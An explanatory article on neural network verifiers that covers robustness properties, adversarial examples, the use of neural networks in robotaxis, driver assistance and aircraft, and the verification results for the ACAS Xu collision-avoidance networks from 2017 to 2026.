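# Neural network verification engines for collision avoidance, autonomous aircraft and self-driving vehicles

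## What does a neural network verifier prove, and why is testing not enough?

A neural network verification engine, or verifier, is a program that tries to prove that a trained neural network obeys a stated rule for every input in a given range. If the network breaks the rule, the verifier may instead find an input for which it does. Interest in verifiers grew as engineers began trying neural networks in aircraft and cars, where a single wrong output can do serious harm and a good test score is weak evidence about untested inputs.

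*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces proofs about software back to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. Turing could do this because mathematics has an exact definition of a factorial. Nobody has an exact definition of "a picture with a cat in it", which is why people train networks for such tasks instead of writing the programs by hand. Neural network verifiers therefore check rules about inputs and outputs that a person can write down in numbers, which is narrower than checking that the network is correct.

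### A network as a formula

A feedforward network passes numbers from input to output through a series of layers of neurons, without loops. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through an activation function. In most of the networks that verifiers handle, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The final layer usually omits the ReLU, so its outputs can be negative. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write a whole layer as zᵢ = σ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where zᵢ₋₁ is the list of values from the previous layer, Wᵢ is the table of weights, bᵢ is the list of biases and σ is the activation function.

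A training algorithm adjusts a network's weights and biases until its outputs on a finite set of examples are close to the desired ones. The weights are then fixed, and the network is an ordinary mathematical function. Engineers expect it to generalise, meaning that it behaves correctly on inputs that were absent from training (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*), but the training procedure does not guarantee this.

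Here is a network small enough to work out by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between -1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
- y = h1 + h2

At the input (0.5, -0.2) the first neuron gives 0.3, the second gives 0.7, and y is 1. At (-1, 0) both sums are -1, both ReLUs return zero, and y is 0. At (1, 1) the first neuron gives 2, the second gives 0, and y is 2. Over the whole square of allowed inputs, y takes every value from 0 to 2 and no others. Without the two ReLUs the formula would reduce to y = 2·x1, a straight line, and there would be little to verify. The ReLUs put bends in the function, which make networks useful but also hard to reason about.

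### Rules that a verifier can check

A property, or specification, consists of a range of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. Albarghouthi calls these the precondition and the postcondition. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the property holds if the output f(x) lies in a set Y whenever the input x lies in a set X. For the small network, X could be the full square and Y could be all values of y up to 2.5.

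Some properties are safety rules, such as Albarghouthi's example that a robot's controller must never choose to move right when there is an obstacle on the right. An engineer has to translate this rule into conditions on the network's inputs and outputs before a verifier can check it. Suppose one input is the distance to the nearest obstacle on the right, and the network outputs a score for each of four directions, with the robot moving in the direction that scores highest. The precondition might be that the distance is between 0 and 0.5 metres while all other inputs lie anywhere in their normal ranges. The postcondition is that some other direction scores higher than "right". Katz and colleagues wrote rules of this kind for the ACAS Xu networks, a set of research networks for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft.

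The other common kind of property is local robustness, which requires the network's decision to stay the same for all inputs within a small distance ε of a given input. For example, the input might be a scanned handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.1, the precondition covers every image x in which no pixel differs from the original image x₀ by more than 0.1, written ‖x - x₀‖∞ ≤ ε. The postcondition is that the original label i* still has the highest score, written y_i* > y_j for every other label j.

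Researchers study local robustness more than any other property because they can check it for any classifier and any image without knowledge of the task. That lack of task knowledge also limits what a proof establishes. A proof for one scanned 7 covers only images close to that scan, so another person's 7 needs its own proof. If the network mislabels the original scan, the proof shows only that it mislabels the nearby images the same way. Albarghouthi agrees with those who think specification, which means finding the right rules to check, is harder than verification.

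### Proved, violated or undecided

A verifier reports one of three results: the property holds for every input in the allowed range, the property is violated, or the verifier could not decide, often because it ran out of time. A report of a violation normally includes a counterexample, which is a specific input in the allowed range that breaks the output condition. For the small network, "y is at most 1.5" is false because the counterexample (1, 1) gives y = 2. "y is at most 2.5" is true because y never exceeds 2, though proving this is harder than it looks.

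Of the two definite verdicts, a violation is easier to check than a proof, because anyone can run the network on the counterexample and look at the output. A claim of proof has no such quick test, and for most hard problems nobody knows the true answer beforehand. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field's annual contest settles disagreements between engines. The engine that claims a violation must prove it, and the organisers accept the claim only if its counterexample works.

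Two words describe how far an engine's verdicts go. An engine is sound if it never reports a violated property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every property of the kind it handles. Soundness alone is cheap, since a program that answered "undecided" to everything would be perfectly sound. Completeness has a catch too, and it lies in the words "given enough time". Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, note that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only a fraction of the questions. (Usage varies a little. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) has a stricter definition of soundness, under which every counterexample must be genuine as well as every proof valid.)

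Many engines are sound but incomplete because they work with an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce and possibly some it cannot. If the whole set meets the output condition, so do the real outputs, and the property is proved. If part of the set breaks the condition, the result is inconclusive, because that part may consist entirely of outputs the network never produces. For example, if an engine establishes that the small network's output lies between 0 and 3, this proves "y is at most 3.5" but does not settle "y is at most 2.5", even though that property also holds. *AI2*, by Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, describes its method as "sound, but incomplete".

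The distance an incomplete verifier can guarantee may be far smaller than the true one. On small networks that label handwritten digits, Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact distance from an image to its nearest misclassified neighbour and compared it with the distance that incomplete verifiers could guarantee. When distance was measured by the largest change to any pixel, the best guarantee was less than half the true distance, so a network robust up to ε = 0.1 would have been certified only up to about 0.05. These networks had not been trained with such verifiers in mind, which put the incomplete methods at a disadvantage.

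### Why tests leave gaps

Testing a network means running it on many inputs and checking the outputs, but there are too many possible inputs to try them all. Even the two-input example has about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ input pairs in standard 32-bit arithmetic, which would take more than 140 years to test at a billion per second. For a 784-pixel image, there are around 10²³⁶ possible images even if each pixel has only two brightness levels. A tester therefore has to pick a sample and hope that the network behaves similarly on the inputs in between.

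Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a tiny change to an image can often make a good classifier mislabel it. It had long seemed safe to hope that a network would keep its answer very close to a tested input, since a change too small to see does not change what a picture shows. The researchers used an optimisation procedure to look for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. They called these altered images adversarial examples.

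Szegedy and colleagues compared crafted changes with random noise on a small digit-recognition network. The network labelled all its training images correctly and got only 1.64% of new test images wrong. Crafted changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, made it mislabel every training image. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, so a tester who only added random noise would have missed the weakness. They described adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits.

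*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation that needs only arithmetic. In a weighted sum over n inputs, with weights of average size m, an attacker can raise each input by ε where its weight is positive and lower it by ε where its weight is negative. Every change then pushes the sum the same way, and the total shift is ε·m·n. With 784 inputs, weights all of size 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the sum moves by 7.84. If the signs of the changes are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.28, 28 times smaller. This gap grows with the number of inputs.

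The same reasoning gives a quick attack on a full network, which computes how the network's error responds to each input and then moves every input by ε in the direction that increases the error. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to change a large image classifier's label for a photograph by shifting each pixel by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. On handwritten digits, with a much larger ε of 0.25, the attack made one network mislabel 89.4% of the images. Adding random noise during training barely helped, with error rates under attack staying between 86% and 91%. Training on adversarial examples lowered the rate to 17.9%.

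More than a decade later, the problem is smaller but still there. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a standard network that labels 94.78% of small colour photographs correctly, but 0% once an attacker may shift each pixel by about 3% of its range. Networks trained to resist attack do far better. The most robust one listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) labels 93.6% of the same kind of photographs correctly without an attack and 75.28% with one. On about 18% of the photographs, then, a tester would see a correct answer but an attacker could obtain a wrong one.

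Most networks may never be attacked, and for those the noise result above is somewhat reassuring. If 1,000 randomly chosen inputs all pass, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in every 1,000 inputs in the range break the rule. But this holds only for inputs drawn the way the tester drew them, and the inputs a vehicle meets in use are distributed differently. For example, the small network violates the false property "y is at most 1.99" at only about one random point in 400, so a hundred random tests would all pass more than three quarters of the time. Nearly all of those violations lie in a thin strip where x1 is close to 1. If x1 came from a sensor that often sat at its maximum reading, the network would break the rule on every one of those readings.

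### What an empty search shows

Testers can look for counterexamples with a falsifier, a program that uses each failed attempt to choose the next input to try. The falsifier in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (Das and Mohalik, 2021) found every violation that the verifiers in the comparison had reported on the ACAS Xu networks, and usually found it faster. This is a good reason to run such a search before attempting a proof, as many verifiers do. A counterexample proves that the network violates the property, but Das and Mohalik are clear that failing to find one does not guarantee that the network satisfies it.

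Even a good search can sometimes miss many violations. Tjeng and colleagues compared a strong attack, projected gradient descent, with their own complete verifier. The attack moves an image step by step in the direction that worsens the network's error, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed range. On a digit network tested at ε = 0.1, the two nearly agreed, with the attack producing errors on 4.11% of the test images against a true figure of 4.38%. On a network of the same design trained for ε = 0.4, the attack reached 39.22%, but the true figure was 48.98%. For almost one image in ten, an adversarial version existed but the attack did not find it. The attack was most likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the allowed range.

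Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, and a better attack can only lower it. The 75.28% in Bunzel's list is also an upper bound.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately planted failures that attacks would miss. They trained 26 networks to give wrong answers at certain inputs chosen in advance and right answers at any other nearby inputs that an attack found. They then ran a stronger attack and discarded every planted counterexample it found. This left 206 properties that are certainly false but that standard attacks fail to refute. Ordinary training does not hide failures so deliberately, so the benchmark does not show how common such cases are in practice. Tjeng and colleagues' digit networks are better evidence of that, because the adversarial examples that the attack missed in them were not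 planted.

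## Where do neural networks help fly aircraft and drive cars today?

Neural networks are in everyday use on public roads, both in robotaxis, which they help steer with nobody at the wheel, and in driver-assistance systems, which a person has to supervise. Some drones use them too. In crewed aircraft, they are mostly still limited to flight tests and research prototypes, and the collision avoidance system that motivates much of the verification literature appears to use lookup tables instead of neural networks. The harm from a wrong output depends on the network's job and on what else in the vehicle can catch the mistake.

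### Robotaxis

The software in a robotaxi has to detect what is around the car (perception), forecast what other road users will do next (prediction) and choose a path (planning). Waymo, a sister company of Google, uses neural networks for perception and prediction, with input from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A perception error could cause the car to fail to detect a pedestrian, and a prediction error could make it pull out in front of another car. There is no driver to step in, so the backup consists of overlapping sensors, other software and remote staff who can advise the car on request.

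Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. It had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and aims to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The service had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

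Over those miles the cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Waymo made this comparison itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the government and that other researchers can download. The human figure is adjusted for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. The figures cover whole cars with all their backups, so they don't measure how often a neural network makes a mistake.

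How often self-driving cars stop for remote help gives some idea of how much they rely on people. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) examined state regulator data for July to September 2026. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California and stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times, about once every 200 miles. They also had 201 collisions, a count that includes any contact, however minor.

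Tesla's robotaxi service is smaller. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, estimated the fleet at 1,000 cars in *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), a file it opened in October after receiving a petition to investigate speeding. Some of these cars are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger could not take over in an emergency. Tesla began commercial Cybercab rides in Austin, Texas, on 3 September. The same day, NHTSA began auditing the data behind Tesla's declaration that the car meets federal safety standards, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

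### Driver assistance

Far more cars have networks that a driver must supervise. NHTSA (2026) estimates that 3.2 million Teslas in the United States have the system that Tesla calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when it fails. FSD senses the road ahead only with cameras.

In early 2024, Tesla announced in the release notes for version 12 of its driving software that a single "end-to-end" network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets. An end-to-end network turns camera images directly into driving decisions, while older designs pass information through a chain of separate programs. With a chain, an engineer can write a rule for a verifier to check about an intermediate value, such as the distance to the car ahead. An end-to-end network may have no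 such value, which makes it harder to write properties for a verifier.

A driver can act as a backup only if they know when to take over. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust. Tesla's FSD has a function that is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this function either missed the problem or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

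Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA did not trace the failures to a particular network, but networks in such systems do jobs like detecting vehicles in camera images. The true number of crashes may be higher, because gaps in Tesla's data made it hard to identify them all. The investigation was still open in July, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more information. Drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

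A car can fail to react because of a design decision rather than a network error. In 2024 two Fords running BlueCruise, a hands-free assistance system, hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, and people died in both crashes. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the probable cause in both cases was that the drivers relied too much on the system and stopped paying attention. It also examined how the cars worked. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph because it worried that the car would brake suddenly for road signs and bridges. Automatic emergency braking was a separate function that needed high confidence from camera and radar together before acting. Proving that a network detects every stationary car would therefore not make the cruise control brake for one at 70 mph.

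### A pedestrian in Tempe

In a well-documented failure of a self-driving car's perception, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018 as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB found that the system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. It classified her first as a vehicle and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never predicted her path correctly.

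Other parts of the software used the label to predict Herzberg's path. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along the neighbouring lane and that an unknown object would stay still. Whenever the label changed, the software treated her as a new object and lost the record of her earlier movement. It also could not label someone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk, and she was not.

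The system determined that a crash was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had designed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, and to rely on the operator instead. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

A verifier could in principle check whether small changes to the sensor data would change a label like this one. That would have addressed only part of the problem, because the wrong label led to harm through hand-written rules about movement and braking.

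### School buses in Austin

More recently, Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped to pick up or drop off children, which is illegal in Texas. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the problem to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the release, cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo did not say whether the new prediction method was a neural network, although its researchers have used neural networks for this task for years. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

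Waymo validated a fix and installed it on all 3,067 affected cars in November 2025. On 12 January 2026, one of its cars in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

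In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether Waymo's fix had been good enough. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo had tested it before release, so the tests appear to have missed situations that came up on the road. Turning "a school bus with its stop arm out" into a range of sensor inputs is much harder than stating the rule in words.

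Waymo also recalled its software twice in 2026 over other hazards. NHTSA wrote in one notice that cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, and in another that they could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. Waymo tightened its weather limits in the first case and restricted freeway driving in the second while its engineers worked on permanent fixes. Such restrictions are one of the more practical backups because a company that controls its whole fleet can impose them quickly.

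### Aircraft and drones

During taxiing and landing, a neural network usually finds the runway or its centreline in camera images and estimates the aircraft's position relative to it. A wrong estimate could steer the aircraft off the pavement or make it land in the wrong place. In 2020 Airbus finished a two-year project in which an A350 airliner taxied, took off and landed automatically with the help of image recognition. About 450 of the project's more than 500 flights only collected video for developing the software. Pilots were on board during the trials and could take over, and Airbus did not put the system into airline service.

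Cockpit functions are at a similar stage. AirPro News' *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI on Rafale Fighter* (2026) reports flight tests of two AI algorithms for the cockpit of a French fighter jet. Dassault aims to use them in a version of the aircraft due in the 2030s. "AI" is a broad term, so these algorithms may not be neural networks.

Small drones are further along in using neural networks, since a mistake usually does less harm. The American manufacturer Skydio sells drones that use neural networks to interpret camera images and steer around obstacles. If the network misses a wire or a thin branch, the drone may hit it unless the person flying it reacts in time. In research, networks have also controlled the flight itself. Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, according to results its developers published in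 2023. Four of its ten losses happened because it hit a gate.

### ACAS X uses lookup tables

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of a possible mid-air collision and recommend a manoeuvre. ACAS Xa gives pilots of large crewed aircraft instructions to climb or descend, while ACAS Xu gives remote pilots of unmanned aircraft a direction to turn. A bad recommendation could bring two aircraft closer together, and the main backup is the pilot, who may see the danger and do something else.

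As far as is publicly known, aircraft do not yet rely on neural networks to avoid collisions, though readers could easily conclude otherwise because many papers on verifiers begin with ACAS Xu. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the decision logic of the whole ACAS X family as a large numeric table and write that people have "suggested" neural networks to compress it. Kochenderfer worked on the early development of ACAS X, so this is close to a first-hand account. The paper is seven years old, but there has been no public sign since of an ACAS X version in service that runs on networks.

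The reason for the suggestion is that certified aircraft computers have little memory and the tables are big. Because some of the real systems were not public, Julian and Kochenderfer built two research versions, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. The VerticalCAS table scores nine recommendations in each of 36.4 million situations. These scores, about 328 million in total, take up 1.22 GB. Nine small networks that approximate the table need only 103 KB.

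Part of this reduction comes from leaving out one input, the other aircraft's vertical speed, for which the table has 39 different values. A table without that input would take up about 32 MB. The networks are still about 300 times smaller than that, rather than 12,000 times. However, they gave the table's recommendation only 94.9% of the time. Some of the disagreements may be harmless, but simulations could not rule out a dangerous one, so the researchers turned to verifiers.

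### How big are these networks?

Neither Waymo nor Tesla seems to have published the size of the networks now in its cars. The closest public figures come from Nvidia, which makes chips and software for self-driving cars. In 2016 its engineers tested a small end-to-end steering network on public roads in New Jersey, with a driver on board. Ten years later Nvidia released Alpamayo 1, a driving model that car companies can use to train smaller networks for their vehicles. The table compares Nvidia's two networks with the research networks for collision avoidance and with Swift's control network, which is separate from its image-processing network.

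| Network | Stage | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS (each of nine) | Research prototype | about 2,900 |
| ACAS Xu (each of 45) | Research prototype | about 13,000 |
| Swift, control only | Drone races | about 21,000 |
| Nvidia steering network (2016) | Road trials | about 250,000 |
| Alpamayo 1 (2026) | Model for developers | about 10 billion |

Verifiers routinely handle networks the size of those in ACAS Xu. They can also often prove local robustness for image classifiers with up to a few million weights, if each pixel is allowed to change by only around 1% or less. Alpamayo 1 has about 750,000 times as many weights as an ACAS Xu network.

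The number of inputs also matters. An ACAS Xu network has five, so an engine can cut the input range into small boxes and check them one at a time. Nvidia's 2016 network takes a colour image of 66 by 200 pixels, which is 39,600 numbers. Halving each number's range once would produce 2³⁹⁶⁰⁰ boxes.

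## What does the ACAS Xu network do, and what has been proved about it?

The ACAS Xu networks are 45 small neural networks that recommend turns to keep an unmanned aircraft away from another aircraft. They approximate a lookup table from an early version of ACAS Xu, and each network covers a different part of that table. Researchers have tested verifiers on these networks since 2017, mostly with the same ten properties. The best verifiers can now prove or disprove all of these standard properties, usually within seconds.

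### Computing the table

The designers of ACAS X treated collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. A state describes the encounter at one moment, including the other aircraft's distance and speed. An action is advice to the pilot. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function scores each action in each state. In HorizontalCAS, the research version that Julian and Kochenderfer built, the reward function penalises near collisions, alerts, and reversals from a left turn to a right turn, so the system should avoid needless turns as well as collisions.

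A computer then works out a score Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. All scores start at zero, and the program repeatedly updates them with this rule:

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R is the reward, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states, and "max" selects the best action a′ in each. The discount factor γ makes the scores converge to fixed values.

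As a made-up example that ignores the discount, suppose a near collision scores -1,000 points and a turn scores -1. If flying straight leads to a near collision 1% of the time and turning does so 0.1% of the time, flying straight scores -10 on average and turning scores -2, so the system advises a turn. If the risk of flying straight were only 0.15%, it would score -1.5, and the system would not advise a turn.

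Sensors cannot determine the state exactly in flight, so ACAS Xu averages each action's scores over several likely states and picks the action with the best average. It can also combine the scores for several nearby aircraft. Both steps require the scores themselves, so a smaller table listing only the best action in each state would not be enough.

### From a table to 45 networks

The full ACAS Xu table took up hundreds of gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains that engineers first made it 180 times smaller by removing states in areas where the scores change smoothly. That left 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which take up more than 2 GB. Modern computers can easily hold that much, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. A version under 120 MB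 would run on older hardware.

Julian and colleagues tried decision trees, which sort the states into groups with a series of yes-or-no tests and store one set of average scores per group. Trees of up to 100 MB gave a different action than the table did in more than 6% of states. A neural network took up 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size.

Small errors in the scores could change the advice, because the two best actions often have nearly equal scores. Ordinary training penalises an error equally whether or not it changes the advice. A network trained this way matched the table's advice in only 72–74% of the states where the table advised a turn. Julian and colleagues then raised the penalty for scoring the best action too low or any other action too high, and the figure rose to 90–94%.

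Julian and colleagues also simulated millions of encounters, in which the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency and slightly worse on one. They attribute the improvement to the network's smoothness, since the table's scores jump from one stored state to the next.

A single large network was slow to run, so the researchers split the job among 45 smaller ones. The table has seven inputs. Two of them only determine which network to use: the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which has nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. Each network takes the other five inputs:

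| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder") | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| θ | Direction in which the intruder lies, relative to one's own heading | -π to π radians |
| ψ | Intruder's heading, relative to one's own | -π to π radians |
| v_own | One's own speed | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| v_int | Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

Positive angles are to the left. The inputs pass through six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each, and the network outputs five scores. One is for "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary. The others are for weak turns of 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns of 3 degrees per second, to the left or right. The lowest score determines the advice, whereas the original table used the highest. All 45 networks together fit in less than 3 MB.

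### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in 2017. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Its input range is:

- 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800
- -0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
- ψ ≥ 3.10
- v_own ≥ 980
- v_int ≥ 960

The output condition requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score, so the network has to recommend a turn. The limit on θ places the intruder within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and the limit on ψ means it is flying in almost exactly the opposite direction.

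A network that obeys property 3 would not necessarily prevent a collision. In the cases the property covers, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and are less than a second from meeting. A strong turn would move the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. The property also allows a turn in either direction. A violation would still be alarming if the aircraft were at the same height. Julian and Kochenderfer describe properties of this kind as "only sanity checks" because they do not guarantee safety over time.

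The table below lists all ten properties. In 2017, Katz and colleagues checked properties 1 to 4 on between 36 and 45 networks each, and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, for a total of 171 checks. The 2026 results come from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, which checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, bringing the total to 186.

| Property | What must hold | 2017 | 2026 |
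|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 45 proved |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" does not have the worst score | 1 proved, 35 violated | 6 proved, 39 violated |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 42 proved, 3 violated |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying the same way but slower: the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 42 proved, 3 violated |
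| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | Proved | Proved |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | Proved | Proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | Unfinished | Violated |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated | Violated |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | Proved | Proved |
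| 10 | Intruder far away, in a different range from property 6: "clear of conflict" | Proved | Proved |

Ladner and colleagues number the 186 questions without naming the properties, so the breakdown for 2026 assumes that they are ordered by property. The results fit this assumption well. For example, the violations of properties 3 and 4 fall on exactly the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out.

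On this reading, the two sets of results differ for one network. Katz and colleagues reported that 35 of the 36 networks they checked violated property 2, but the 2026 results contain only 34 violations. Rounding could be the cause, since Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic and warned that their program did not guarantee correct verdicts. The cause could also be a small difference in how the two groups wrote the property.

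### What a violation means in flight

A violation does not show how common inputs that break the rule are, or whether an aircraft would ever meet one. Of the 47 violations, 39 concern property 2, which covers an unusual part of the input range. There, the aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more, faster than sound at sea level, and the intruder is at least 17 km away and moving at no more than about 40 miles per hour.

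If "clear of conflict" has the worst score there, the network recommends a turn. A remote pilot might question this advice, but an autopilot following it would start turning. The turn may well be unnecessary, but the pilot would usually have time to correct it because the intruder is more than 40 seconds away even on a head-on course.

Katz and colleagues considered these violations acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so they may advise an aircraft that is already turning to continue even when the intruder is far away. This explains at most 34 of the 39 cases. In the other five, the previous advice was "clear of conflict", so the bias should have improved the score for "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues had not tested those networks for property 2.

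The six violations of properties 3 and 4 are probably sensible behaviour. They occur in networks for which the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another 60 seconds. In property 3 the intruder passes above or below in less than a second, and in property 4 the aircraft passes the intruder within about nine seconds. Telling the pilot that no turn is necessary seems right, so the fault is in applying the properties to networks they do not suit.

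The violations of properties 7 and 8 are harder to excuse. In property 7, the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have 100 seconds before they lose vertical separation, yet for some input the network recommends a strong turn. In property 8, the previous advice was "weak left", yet for some input the network switches to something other than "weak left" or "clear of conflict". This could confuse a pilot, particularly if the new advice were to turn right. Katz and colleagues found that the network's advice in their counterexample differed from the table's. They planned to retrain the network to correct this discrepancy, which simulations had already revealed.

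The proof of Property 5 shows that the network never recommends a left turn when an intruder approaches from the left within the stated range. But the proof covers only a single piece of advice from one network. It does not show that a series of recommendations keeps two aircraft apart, which also depends on how both aircraft move.

### From days to seconds

Katz and colleagues compared their engine, Reluplex, with five existing general-purpose solvers on eight easy questions about these networks. Each question was whether one output could reach a certain value, and the time limit was four hours per question. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds, while the best of the other solvers answered three.

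The ten properties were much harder to check. Reluplex averaged about 5 minutes per network on property 4 and 2.7 hours per network on the property 1 cases it finished. Property 6, which applied to only one network, took 50 hours. In total, Reluplex took about ten days to settle 166 questions and ran out of time on the other five.

Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness at five arbitrary input points for one network. At three of them, they proved that changing each input value by up to 0.1, on the network's internal scale, could not change the advice. At the other two, they proved this for changes of up to 0.025 but found counterexamples at 0.05.

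By VNN-COMP 2026, three engines could settle all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. They were α,β-CROWN (from a team led by the University of Illinois), PyRAT (from the French research organisation CEA) and Vibecheck (from Stony Brook University). All three reported 139 properties proved and 47 violated. PyRAT answered more than 90% of the questions in under two seconds, though one proof took 25 seconds. α,β-CROWN found most violations in about 0.3 seconds.

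Vibecheck took 8.4 seconds on property 6, which had taken Reluplex 50 hours. Reluplex never finished property 7, but each of the three engines took less than two seconds on it because the property has a counterexample.

Better algorithms explain only part of this improvement. Reluplex was a proof-of-concept program, while the three engines in 2026 ran on machines with 32 virtual processors and a graphics chip. The competition's times also exclude each engine's startup time of a few seconds. Still, faster hardware alone is unlikely to explain a difference of about 20,000 times on property 6.

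### Two new sets of questions

The 2026 competition added two sets of 50 questions about ACAS Xu networks, called "isomorphic" and "monotonic". Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of these sets when they published the results, so the questions' exact content is unclear. The competition's new file format, unlike the older one, does allow one question to involve several networks or several runs of the same network.

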